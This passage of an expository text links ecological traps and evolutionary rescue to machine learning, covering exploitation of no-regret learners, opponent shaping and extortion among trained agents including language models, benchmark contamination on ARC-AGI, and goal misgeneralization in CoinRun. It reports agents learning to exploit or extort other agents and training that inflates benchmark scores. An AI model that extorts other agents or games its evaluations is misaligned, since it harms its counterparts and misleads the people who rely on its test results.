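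In other games, an opponent can benefit from facing a no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues compare the opponent's payoff with the *Stackelberg value*, which is what a player can get by publicly committing to a mixture of actions and letting the other player choose its best reply. The Stackelberg value is at least as much as the player would get in any Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing alone), and often more. They prove that in a long game the opponent can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round, provided that none of the learner's actions could be replaced by a mixture of its other actions that always does at least as well. The opponent repeats the mixture it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the intended reply is clearly the learner's best. Any other reply adds to the learner's regret, so the learner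 seldom chooses one.

Some algorithms let the opponent gain more than this. Several popular ones, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3, are *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is at or near the highest. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which an opponent can exploit this. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's.

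| Opponent plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose that the game lasts 1,000 rounds, that the opponent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest, and that the learner always picks the action with the best total so far. In the first half the learner picks Left, whose total rises to 50. In the second half that total falls by 1 a round, and at about round 550 it drops below Right's total of zero. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total is −500 at halfway and doesn't catch up until the end. The learner therefore picks Right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent gets 2 points in each. The opponent averages 0.9 points a round, compared with its Stackelberg value of 0.

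The learner has no regret, because its total is 0 and no single action would have earned more. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned about 450 points more. A learner with *no swap regret* avoids this loss, because over a long game it does about as well as if it had replaced each action with its best substitute. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, or in a game where the payoffs always add up to the same total.

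A mean-based learner makes the same kind of mistake as an insect that keeps returning to a dried-up patch of flowers, because a long history outweighs recent evidence. In the learner's case, an opponent has created that history on purpose.

Deng and colleagues left open how an opponent could calculate its best plan against a mean-based learner. Researchers are still studying how hard this calculation is, in papers such as *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026). A learner may therefore be exploitable in principle even when its opponent has no practical way to find the best plan.

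### Training programs to shape their opponents

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. Two such programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two programs' adjustable settings and V₁ the first program's expected score. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase

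V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

while a LOLA learner changes it to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the opponent is about to make in its own settings. That change depends partly on θ₁, so the first program can influence it. When two LOLA learners trained against each other, they learned tit for tat.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes LOLA's limitations and the methods that followed. LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, and it accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's next update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, from 2022, avoids both problems by treating the opponent's learning as part of a longer game. The program plays many episodes, the opponent learns between them, and training maximizes the program's total reward across all of them. A 2024 method called Shaper does this with a single, simpler network.

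Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play games of 20 rounds. One copy updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and received a running count of the results, so it could learn how its moves affected the first copy's training. In the prisoner's dilemma, when neither copy was a shaper, both learned to defect and averaged 1 point. A shaper led its opponent into behaviour it could exploit, both in that game and in two other competitive games. In two cooperative games, shaping improved the players' joint results.

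Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that exploitation can also arise without any explicit attempt to shape an opponent. They trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning on the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which let the players exchange messages. They didn't name the prisoner's dilemma and called its moves A and B, to keep the models from relying on what they had read about it. The models became greedy in all three games. Greedy models could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, because it was too cooperative.

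The researchers then used a successor to LOLA called Advantage Alignment. It reinforces moves that benefit the opponent when the agent has done well in recent rounds, and moves that harm the opponent when the agent has done badly. The resulting agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When the researchers stopped one of these agents from learning further and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner could not exploit it and became more cooperative. Training requires information about both players' rewards, which competing companies might not share, but the trained agent can play without it.

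### Agents that adapt during a game

In these methods, shapers influence opponents that learn by changing their weights. A language model can also adjust its behaviour to the moves so far in a game without changing its weights, a form of *in-context adaptation*. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, sometimes better, and adapted quickly when an opponent changed its strategy partway through.

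*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows with small neural networks that this ability to adapt also makes an agent vulnerable to extortion. The games lasted 100 rounds. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

The researchers first trained an agent against opponents with random fixed strategies, each of which responded only to the previous round. The agent learned to identify an opponent's strategy from its moves and switch to the best response within a single game. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first one by exploiting its tendency to adapt. It scored about 0.9 a round with the researchers' main training method and about 1.25 with a standard one. Mutual cooperation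 would have given it 1 a round, more than it got with the main method, but even then it scored higher than the agent it extorted.

The frozen agent's adaptation worked well when every opponent had a fixed strategy, because the agent could then predict an opponent's play from its recent moves. The extorter instead used its moves to change the agent's behaviour. As before, whether this is a trap depends on whether the extorter would respond to a refusal. If the extorter also adapts during the game, refusing may lead to better terms.

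Weis and colleagues next trained two extorters against each other, and the extorters moved towards cooperation. Each partly succeeded in making the other cooperate, and training then reinforced the result. Sigmund and Nowak expected two extorters to get nothing, but they had in mind extorters with fixed strategies, while Weis and colleagues' agents adapted both during a game and between games.

Agents also learned to cooperate with each other without separate stages, when they played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies and didn't know which kind of opponent they faced. This happened with both training methods, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random starting points. When they told the agents who the opponent was, or left out the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. Cooperation therefore seems to depend on agents having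 to adapt to an unknown opponent, which also exposes them to extortion.

The outcome was less reliable in the staged experiment. With the standard training method, pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random starting point. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their findings could extend to large language models, which already adapt in context and have trained on varied material. But Piche and colleagues' language models had both advantages and still became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. Those models trained against other learning agents, without a varied set of fixed opponents, and Weis and colleagues' small networks also learned to defect in the same conditions. Training language models against a similar mixture of learning agents and fixed opponents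 would show whether the mixture prevents greedy behavior.

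## What traps do to populations and how they end

A trap lowers the fitness of the individuals in it, but the population may still grow, depending on how many of its members are in the trap.

Suppose that a bird population multiplies by 1.2 a year in good habitat and by 0.6 in a trap. If a share p of the pairs settle in the trap, the whole population multiplies by

1.2 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p = 1.2 − 0.6p

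The population grows as long as p is below one third. Now suppose the landscape has room for 150 pairs, 30 of them in the trap, and the birds prefer the trap. The first 30 pairs settle there and the rest use the good habitat.

| Pairs in the population | Share in the trap | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20% | 1.08 |
| 120 | 25% | 1.05 |
| 90 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 100% | 0.60 |

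A population of more than 90 pairs grows until the landscape is full, and one with fewer than 90 dies out. If a hard winter cuts 150 pairs to 75, the number falls slowly at first, to 72 after one year and 68 after two. After eight years only about 25 pairs remain, all of them in the trap, and the 120 good territories are empty.

Biologists call a drop in growth at low numbers an *Allee effect*. An equal-preference trap of the same size would not cause one here. If the birds settled at random, about a fifth would be in the trap at any population size, and the population would recover from the hard winter at 8% a year.

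### Models of preferred traps

Several models published in 2001 reached similar conclusions. Delibes, Gaona and Ferreras modelled an "attractive sink", a preferred habitat where deaths outnumber births, and found that an Allee effect speeds up the decline of small populations. In a model by Donovan and Thompson, migratory songbirds were likely to die out when traps made up more than 30% of their habitat. The 30% limit is close to the one third above only by coincidence, since the limit depends on the growth rates.

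Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, modelled two habitats whose territories varied in quality. Animals filled the best territories first, and habitat A was originally better than habitat B. They then lowered breeding success in A while the animals went on choosing as before. A small reduction did little harm because crowding still pushed many animals into B. With a 32% reduction, the population could settle at either a high or a very low number, and a run of bad years could move it from the high number to the low one. A 40% reduction made extinction certain, although the landscape could have supported more than half the original population if the animals had switched to preferring B.

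They also ran simulations with random catastrophes, which halved survival in about 3% of years. When breeding success in A fell by 35%, more than half of the populations died out within 200 years, and when it fell by 40%, about 90% did. No population died out if its members knew at once which habitat was now better.

Animals that settle near others of their own kind may be at particular risk from traps. Boström-Einarsson and colleagues found young damselfish joining adults on dead coral, and they cite simulations in which this habit, combined with a trap, leads to extinction.

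### Spoiled habitat and added habitat

Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012) compared two ways a trap can form in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*. In a *degradation trap*, the best habitat deteriorates but stays attractive, like the sprayed forest described earlier. In a *novel-habitat trap*, land that the animals had not used becomes attractive but remains bad for them, as when builders lay asphalt near a stream.

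The researchers simulated migratory birds in a landscape with room for 1,000. At first the population could grow by about 7% a year in the better habitat and 2% in the other. After 20 years they introduced either a degradation trap or a novel-habitat trap of the same size and quality, then ran the simulation for another 100 years. Degradation traps led to extinction more often. Novel-habitat traps left some of the best habitat intact, and the birds that bred there partly made up for the losses.

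Part of the difference comes from the design, since a degradation trap also lowers the landscape's average quality. When Fletcher and colleagues made this average equal across the traps, degradation traps were still more dangerous, but by a smaller margin.

This does not necessarily conflict with the meta-analysis described in connection with pest control, in which traps caused by a more attractive cue alone did the most harm. That analysis measured harm to the trapped animals, while Fletcher and colleagues followed whole populations. For example, a road can kill every mayfly egg laid on it without making the stream less productive.

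### Traps among many patches

Most landscapes have more than two kinds of habitat. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled a *metapopulation*, a set of local populations linked by animals that move between them. Their landscapes had 3 to 50 patches of varying size, quality and position. The researchers turned 10% to 100% of the patches into traps by lowering survival or the number of young there and making the patches up to ten times as attractive. Animals were more likely to move to near, large or attractive patches.

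The researchers tried 3,000 combinations of settings and kept the 2,688 in which traps formed and the metapopulation could have sustained itself without them. Traps cut the growth rate by about 45% in the median case, compared with the same landscape without traps. The share of patches that were traps was among the strongest influences on both growth and expected time to extinction. The traps' attractiveness affected growth but had little effect on time to extinction. Traps that reduced survival slowed growth more than those that reduced the number of young.

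Highly mobile species suffered more, although mobility usually helps animals recolonise empty patches. They probably come across traps more often, and their young are less likely to stay in a good patch.

In rare cases a trap helped the population, mainly when it did little harm and lay between good patches, so that animals used it as a stepping stone. Hale and colleagues then simulated mobile animals in good landscapes with a few very attractive but nearly harmless traps. A benefit was 19 times as likely in these simulations as in the main set.

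Hale and colleagues found that the harm increased with the share of traps, with no threshold like the 30% in the songbird model. They attribute this to the continuous variation among their patches. The way they calculated growth may also explain it. They used the patches and the movements between them, regardless of how full the patches were, which would rule out the low-density collapse in the two-habitat example. Their model also left out learning and evolution.

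### Evidence from real populations

Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* that the argument that traps threaten populations relies almost entirely on simulations. They gathered data on 100 species that researchers had found in traps. About half were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of all birds, 20% of mammals and 41% of amphibians. The difference does not show that traps caused the declines, because researchers may be more likely to study rare species.

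The Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard is one of a few better-documented cases. People planted trees in its desert habitat, which gave its predators places to perch. The lizards still preferred the planted habitat, and according to Robertson and Blumstein, the trap wiped out one of the two remaining populations.

### Evolving out of a trap

*Evolutionary rescue* occurs when a population that would have died out recovers because it evolves. Suppose 1,000 pairs live beside a trap large enough for all of them. Ten pairs avoid it and multiply by 1.2 a year, while the rest multiply by 0.6, and all offspring inherit their parents' preference. The population falls to about 60 pairs after eight years and then grows, because by then most of the survivors avoid the trap. A population that started with 100 pairs, only one of which avoided the trap, would fall to about six and could easily die out by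 chance.

Fletcher and colleagues used the *Price equation* to separate selection from inheritance. In their notation,

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where w is fitness, w̄ is its average, z is a trait and Δz̄ is the change in its average over a generation. The first term on the right measures how fitness varies with the trait, and the second measures how offspring differ from their parents. Let z be 1 for a bird that prefers the trap and 0 for one that avoids it. If every bird gets its choice and passes it on exactly, the second term is zero and the first is −0.6p(1 − p). When half the birds prefer the trap, that is −0.15. Dividing by the average fitness of 0.9 shows that their share falls from one half to one third in a single generation.

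If all the birds prefer the trap, the covariance is zero and selection cannot change the preference. Some birds may breed in good habitat because the trap is full, but they pass on the same preference as the rest. Errors in inheritance can help by producing a few birds with different preferences. In simulations by Fletcher and colleagues, the size of these errors and the initial strength of the preference most influenced whether a population died out, stayed in the trap or escaped.

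Kokko and Sutherland also found that rescue by selection needed plenty of inherited variation. It worked better for short-lived animals with large broods, while learning from one's own breeding failures worked better for long-lived ones. The most successful rule was for an animal to prefer the type of habitat it was born in, which prevented extinction in all their simulations.

The two-habitat example shows why. It starts with 60 pairs, half in the trap and half in the good habitat. If the birds always prefer the trap, the population falls to 54 pairs after one year, 47 after two and 38 after three. If they and their young instead settle in the type of habitat where they hatched, the numbers are 54, 54 and 58, because the good habitat produces more young that return to it. Hale and colleagues found that this preference for the birth habitat usually weakened the effect of traps but sometimes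 strengthened it. They describe loons in Wisconsin that choose lakes like the one where they hatched, even when other kinds of lake produce more and fitter young.

A population can also escape by evolving to do better in the trap. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* considers insects that lay their eggs in an invasive host where the larvae cannot survive. These insects may escape if females evolve to avoid that host or larvae evolve to overcome its defences.

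### Old responses to new cues

Selection can also change which cue triggers a response. Female lampreys, for example, use a second compound to tell males from larvae. In *Plastic responses to past environments shape adaptation to novel selection pressures*, Coates, Comeault and colleagues (2025) found something similar in the gene activity of sea campion. This plant normally grows on salty coasts, but some populations have colonised abandoned mines contaminated with zinc.

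The researchers compared two mine populations, which had adapted to zinc independently, with nearby coastal plants. They grew plants in salty water and measured gene activity in the roots, then reanalysed an earlier experiment that used zinc. Among coastal plants, zinc altered the activity of nearly half of all genes, mostly in ways that seemed harmful. Both mine populations had evolved a different response to zinc in 91 genes. In 28 of these, the new response went in the same direction as the coastal plants' response to salt. In 30 other genes, activity in mine plants was permanently at a level similar to the one salt triggers in coastal plants.

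Coates and colleagues conclude that responses to an old cue, salt, provided material for adaptation to a new one, zinc. The salt response did not protect the first colonists, because no gene reacted to both salt and zinc in the same way in all four populations. The mine plants had also lost most of their salt responses. The main limitation is that the study used today's coastal plants in place of the mine plants' ancestors, so the researchers had to infer the order of events from the pattern of gene activity. The study also shows how plants adapted to a harsh place, which is not quite the same as escaping a trap.

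### When a stronger response adds to the harm

Plasticity often helps a population survive a sudden change, but Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, found that it can also prevent rescue. In their model, each organism develops a trait

z = a + bc

where c is the cue and b is the strength of the response. The average environment then shifts far outside its old range, and cue reliability may change too. They measure reliability as ρ, the correlation between the environment during development and the one that later determines fitness.

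After the shift, the cue takes extreme values. If it rises from about 0 to about 10, increasing b by only 0.1 moves the trait by a whole unit. Selection therefore acts strongly on b, and the population soon evolves a response almost as strong as a perfectly reliable cue would justify. This brings the average trait close to its new best value, but the environment still fluctuates. Suppose that b = 1 would be the right response to a perfect cue and that the fluctuations have a variance of 1. If we ignore further genetic change, the variance of the mismatch between trait and environment is

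1 + b² − 2bρ

With no response (b = 0), the variance of the mismatch is 1. With a full response (b = 1), it is 0.2 if ρ is 0.9, but 1.4 if ρ is 0.3. A full response reduces the mismatch only if ρ is above 0.5.

Ashander and colleagues found that a population can be rescued only if the cue's reliability is above a critical level, which depends on the size of the shift and how much plasticity varies genetically. Below that level, fluctuations can drive the population to extinction even after its average trait has reached the best value. The evolved increase in plasticity often more than quadrupled the growth lost to fluctuations.

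This result depends on the new environment exposing more inherited variation than the old one. Ashander and colleagues cite reviews in which new or stressful conditions reduced such variation as often as they increased it. When variation does not increase, their model predicts no surge in plasticity and so no extinction from this cause.

### Tipping points

Evolution can also be too slow to keep up with a steady change. Suppose the best value of a trait moves by 0.2 units a generation, and selection closes a tenth of the gap between the population and that value each time. The gap then settles at 2 units, where selection closes it by 0.2 units a generation, as fast as the change widens it. The population survives only if it can sustain itself that far from the best value. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, use a model of this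 kind to find the critical rate of change beyond which a population must die out.

In this example, selection grows stronger as the gap widens, but *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a 2025 review, describes models in which it doesn't keep growing stronger. If selection can never move the trait by more than 0.15 units a generation, a population that has to move by 0.2 has passed an evolutionary tipping point and falls further behind each generation.

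Another kind of tipping point occurs when a population must switch to a qualitatively different strategy for coping with change. *Evolutionary adaptation of high‐diversity communities to changing environments* cites Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), who found that some climatic changes force such a switch, and that the population often goes extinct even if it was well adapted before.

The desert plants described earlier illustrate the danger. If plentiful rain, once a perfectly reliable cue, starts to fail in one year out of 20, the best strategy is no longer to germinate every seed but to keep some dormant. A population that has lost its dormant seeds dies out the first time the cue fails, even though the cue is still 95% reliable.

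### Removing a trap

People can often remove a trap faster than a population can evolve out of it. In the two-habitat example, half of the 60 pairs are in the trap. To stop the decline, managers would have to raise yearly growth in the trap from 0.6 to at least 0.8. If they made the trap unattractive or kept the birds out of it, all 60 pairs would use the good habitat and grow by 20% a year. Even destroying the trap would help, although it would remove a fifth of the territories.

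Robertson and Blumstein describe examples of each approach. Young African penguins look for food in cold water with plenty of chlorophyll, which used to indicate sardines and anchovies, but overfishing has removed most of the fish. The South African population has shrunk by 5.6% a year since 1978. Experimental fishing closures improved the survival and condition of chicks and raised population growth by up to one percentage point a year, far too little to reverse the decline. As an example of limiting access, Robertson and Blumstein suggest putting nets over commercial fish ponds that attract red-necked grebes, because the fish there are too large for the grebes' chicks to eat.

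Other measures change the cues. A grid of white lines on a solar panel almost eliminates its attraction for three families of aquatic insects that would otherwise lay eggs on it. Where lit bridges draw insects away from a river, lamps at the base can keep them near the water. The trap for the jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles was easier to remove, because the manufacturer redesigned the bottles without the bumps.

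The largest programme is for sea turtles in Florida, where more than 80 coastal municipalities have adopted lighting recommendations and a power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights. Robertson and Blumstein report a hundredfold increase in green turtle nest counts and attribute it to these and other conservation efforts. But turtles take decades to mature and the lighting measures began in the early 2000s, so hatchlings saved by better lamps can account for little of that increase. Counting the hatchlings that reach the sea would test the lamps more directly.

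### Butterflies that adapted to a weed

Adaptation can itself create a trap, as Singer and Parmesan (2018) show in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*. They studied an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America, in a meadow on a cattle ranch. The butterflies originally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small native plant that dies early in the season. According to *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, a plant must stay edible for about a month after a female lays her eggs on it, or the caterpillars will be too small to enter dormancy, which lasts until the next year.

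Ranchers had introduced a plantain, *Plantago lanceolata*, which lives for several years and stays edible for longer than the native plant. The butterflies did well on it immediately, although they had not adapted to it. According to Singer and Parmesan, it freed them from a trade-off they faced on the native plant, between laying more eggs and having more of their young survive. Selection then favoured females that preferred plantain, and Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm* reports that by 2005 the whole population depended on it. The researchers had warned in 1993 that people could change their land use faster than the butterflies could evolve.

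After ranching ended in 2005, other plants took over the meadow. The butterflies could no longer use the plantain, and the population soon died out. *Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology*, a 2025 review, notes that the original host plant was still abundant.

Until 2005, plantain was a good choice for the butterflies, so there was no trap. When ranching ended, preferring plantain became fatal while a better plant was available, so the case resembles a degradation trap. The butterflies could not escape by evolving a different preference because earlier selection had left all the females with the same one, and under the Price equation, selection cannot change a trait that does not vary.

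UT Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction* describes the study as the first hard evidence of this process in real time, although European biologists have long suspected that it caused many butterfly extinctions in Europe. The study covers only one population, but later events support its explanation. In 2013 and 2014, checkerspots that fed only on *Collinsia* recolonised the meadow, so this native plant could still support them. If some females in the old population had kept laying eggs on it, the population might have survived the end of ranching.

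## AI models in environments unlike their training

Training an AI model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The weights usually stay fixed after that, but the model can still change its behaviour in response to examples, instructions or the results of its earlier moves in its current input. This *in-context adaptation* resembles phenotypic plasticity, with the input as the cue and the fixed weights as the reaction norm. It can also go wrong for a similar reason, when a model meets something outside its *training distribution*, the range of tasks and inputs it was trained on.

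### How training produces a prior

Suppose developers train a model to predict coin tosses. Half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. The developers repeatedly pick a coin, show the model some tosses, ask how likely the next one is to land heads, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

During training the model will see many sequences with 6 heads in 10 tosses. An 80% coin is 16 times as likely as a 20% coin to produce one, so 16 out of every 17 come from 80% coins. The chance that the next toss lands heads is therefore

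16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76

Training pushes the model towards 76% because any other answer would give a larger average error. An observer who starts out certain that every coin is one of these two kinds would get the same answer from Bayes' rule. The model comes to act as if it held that prior, even if it never applies Bayes' rule, just as organisms act as if they held priors shaped by evolution.

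Suppose the model is now tested on a fair coin. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, it predicts heads at about 76%, although the true chance is 50%. A learner with a flat prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely, predicts (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%. But the model's narrow prior helps on the coins used in training. After 8 heads in 10 tosses of a coin with an 80% chance of heads, the trained model predicts 80% and the flat-prior learner predicts 75%.

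More tosses do not correct the error. The model's odds in favour of the 80% coin are 4 to the power of (heads − tails), so it predicts 50% only when heads and tails are equal in number. With a fair coin, the chance of a tie is about 25% after 10 tosses and 8% after 100. After 100 tosses, one side leads by at least four in about three-quarters of cases. The odds are then at least 256 to 1, and the model's prediction is within a quarter of a percentage point of 80% or 20%. If the other side later takes the lead, the model becomes nearly certain of the other kind of coin.

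This prior gives fair coins a probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, no amount of evidence can raise it. More tosses only help the model choose between two wrong answers. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it would settle on 80%. An organism that is 90% sure of its environment, by contrast, can change its mind after enough contrary cues.

This is a trap by the definition used so far. On the fair coin, a model that answers 80% or 20% has an average squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answers 50%.

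A real network only approximates this ideal learner. A training coin would produce 50 heads in 100 tosses about once in 60 billion sequences, so training hardly affects how the network responds to one. Only experiments can show whether it would answer 80% or, by chance, give a sensible answer that the ideal learner would not.

### Where the parallel with evolution holds

Evolution works slowly across many lives and shapes how an animal learns within one life. Similarly, AI training works slowly across many tasks and shapes how a model learns from a single input. In *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024), Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues argue that the slow process can make learning much faster by building in assumptions about the tasks. Rats that fall sick, for example, readily associate the sickness with a flavour they tasted some time before, but not with a light or sound that accompanied it. This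 assumption usually helps because food is a likelier cause of sickness than a flashing light. Conservationists rely on a similar bias when they train quolls to avoid toads.

Arnold and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that had to reach a target in ten steps. For each task, they rotated the agent's view by a random angle, so the agent first had to learn how its movements related to what it saw. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each attempt, needed more than 3,000 attempts to do this well. The researchers then let a population of agents evolve new ways of updating their own connections. The evolved agents learned about 300 times faster and stopped using the reward.

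These agents still changed their connections as they learned, so this is not in-context adaptation, but it shows what the slow process contributes. Their speed could also become a weakness, because every task used a rotation and evolution therefore did not select for the ability to handle a mirror image. A mirrored view would presumably confuse them, while a slower agent that learned from reward could still learn to handle it.

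### Where it fails

Natural selection has no aim, but developers choose the score that training improves, which may differ from what they or their users want. Whether a model is in a trap therefore depends on whose purposes we use to judge that an outcome is worse.

Developers can also retrain a model. If they notice the problem with fair coins, they can add some to the training set, whereas a population in a trap needs inherited variation and several generations to adapt. But Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, point out that training a network on a new task tends to destroy what it learned before, unless developers also keep training it on old examples. They compare ordinary training to selection on one initial pool of random weights, without the new variants that an evolving population keeps producing.

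Copies of a model have even less variation, since they all share the same weights. If a million copies meet the same unfamiliar situation, they are likely to make the same kind of mistake, like a lineage whose members all follow the same cue. However, developers often train several models and keep the best, which adds some of the variation that a single training run lacks.

### How varied the training has to be

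In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, stay confined to their training tasks. In each task, a hidden formula turned inputs into outputs, and the network had to predict the next output after seeing some examples.

When training included few formulas, the network treated a new problem as if it had to involve one of them. Above a threshold, on the order of 10,000 formulas in the main experiment, it behaved almost as if any formula of that type were possible, and it solved problems with formulas that were not in its training set. An ideal learner with the training set as its prior would have kept choosing among the old formulas, so the network did better on new tasks because it departed from that ideal.

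*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why by describing a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising the training tasks gives the best predictions on those tasks but requires a more complicated solution than a general rule does. With enough further training, a network can switch from the general rule to relying on the memorised tasks. More varied training tasks delay this switch.

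The new formulas in the 2023 experiments were of the same type as the old ones, which limits what we can conclude from the result about novelty. For example, if the training coins land heads 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 90% of the time, the ideal learner will settle within five percentage points of the truth for any coin in that range. But if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, it will predict about 50% each time, even though the next result is certain. The learner with a flat prior will do the same, because both assume that each toss is independent of the last.

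Large language models are trained on much more varied material. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models' predictions were often skewed at first, but they changed with the tosses roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and the remaining errors came mainly from the initial skew. The models evidently gave the coin's true bias some probability from the start, so more tosses improved their predictions.

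Developers can train the most advanced models on such varied material that a test of adaptation no longer measures adaptation. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to measure it. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation kept its official test puzzles private and made each one different from the others.

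The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can get around this. A model invents and solves similar puzzles, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model has seen something close to almost any puzzle on the test, so it needs to adapt little or not at all. In the coin example, this would be like adding coins until the test coin is one of them.

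The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, perhaps unintentionally. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score.

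### When training produces a fixed habit

Training on many tasks does not always produce a model that adapts. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2022), Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler studied when it does, using mathematical analysis and experiments with trained networks. The networks learned to adapt if the tasks differed enough and each one lasted long enough. Otherwise they learned a fixed behaviour, even when adapting would have been very useful in principle but the task ended before the network could learn enough to benefit.

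The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of an animal that could try a second food at the start of each spell. The animal gained by sampling only if spells lasted at least three visits, so an agent trained on spells of two visits would learn never to sample. If it then met spells of 100 visits, it would miss an average gain of 146.5 units per spell, because training had removed the behaviour that could have revealed the change.

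What looks like a fixed habit in a current model may instead result from missing information about its earlier moves. An agent with fixed weights can learn from those moves only if some record of them remains in its input. The *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and a test, controls how much of that record the model receives.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of enabling two settings for the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available. The other, called compaction, condensed the history when it grew long. In one of the benchmark's games, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

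The result is plausible, although OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. The model had the same weights in both cases, so its low score partly reflected what it could remember, a problem similar to that of minnows in cloudy water.

### An agent that ran past the coin

A model can also adapt competently while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

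In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, and nothing favoured the first rule over the second. The end of the level stopped being a reliable cue when the researchers moved the coin. The agent could easily have reached the coin in its new position, so its failure resembles an evolutionary trap, except that training produced the behaviour instead of evolution. The agent could not learn during the test because its weights were fixed.

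The researchers found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. However, it is hard to know in advance which features to separate. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training would do little to correct this behavior.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their preferred methods look for training levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, instead of choosing levels at random. A rare level with the coin in an unusual place then appears much more often. In small grid-world games, agents trained this way were less likely to pursue the wrong goal than agents trained on random levels, although the methods didn't always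 find the best possible behaviour.

This is progress on the CoinRun problem, but the agents were small and the games were simple. A similar experiment on a large language model would be much harder to interpret. The CoinRun researchers knew which two features always went together in training, whereas nobody has a full list of such pairs for a model trained on much of the internet. People can tell a language model its goal in words, which they could not do with the CoinRun agent, but the model still has to apply those words to situations its training did not cover.

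### Games with no instructions

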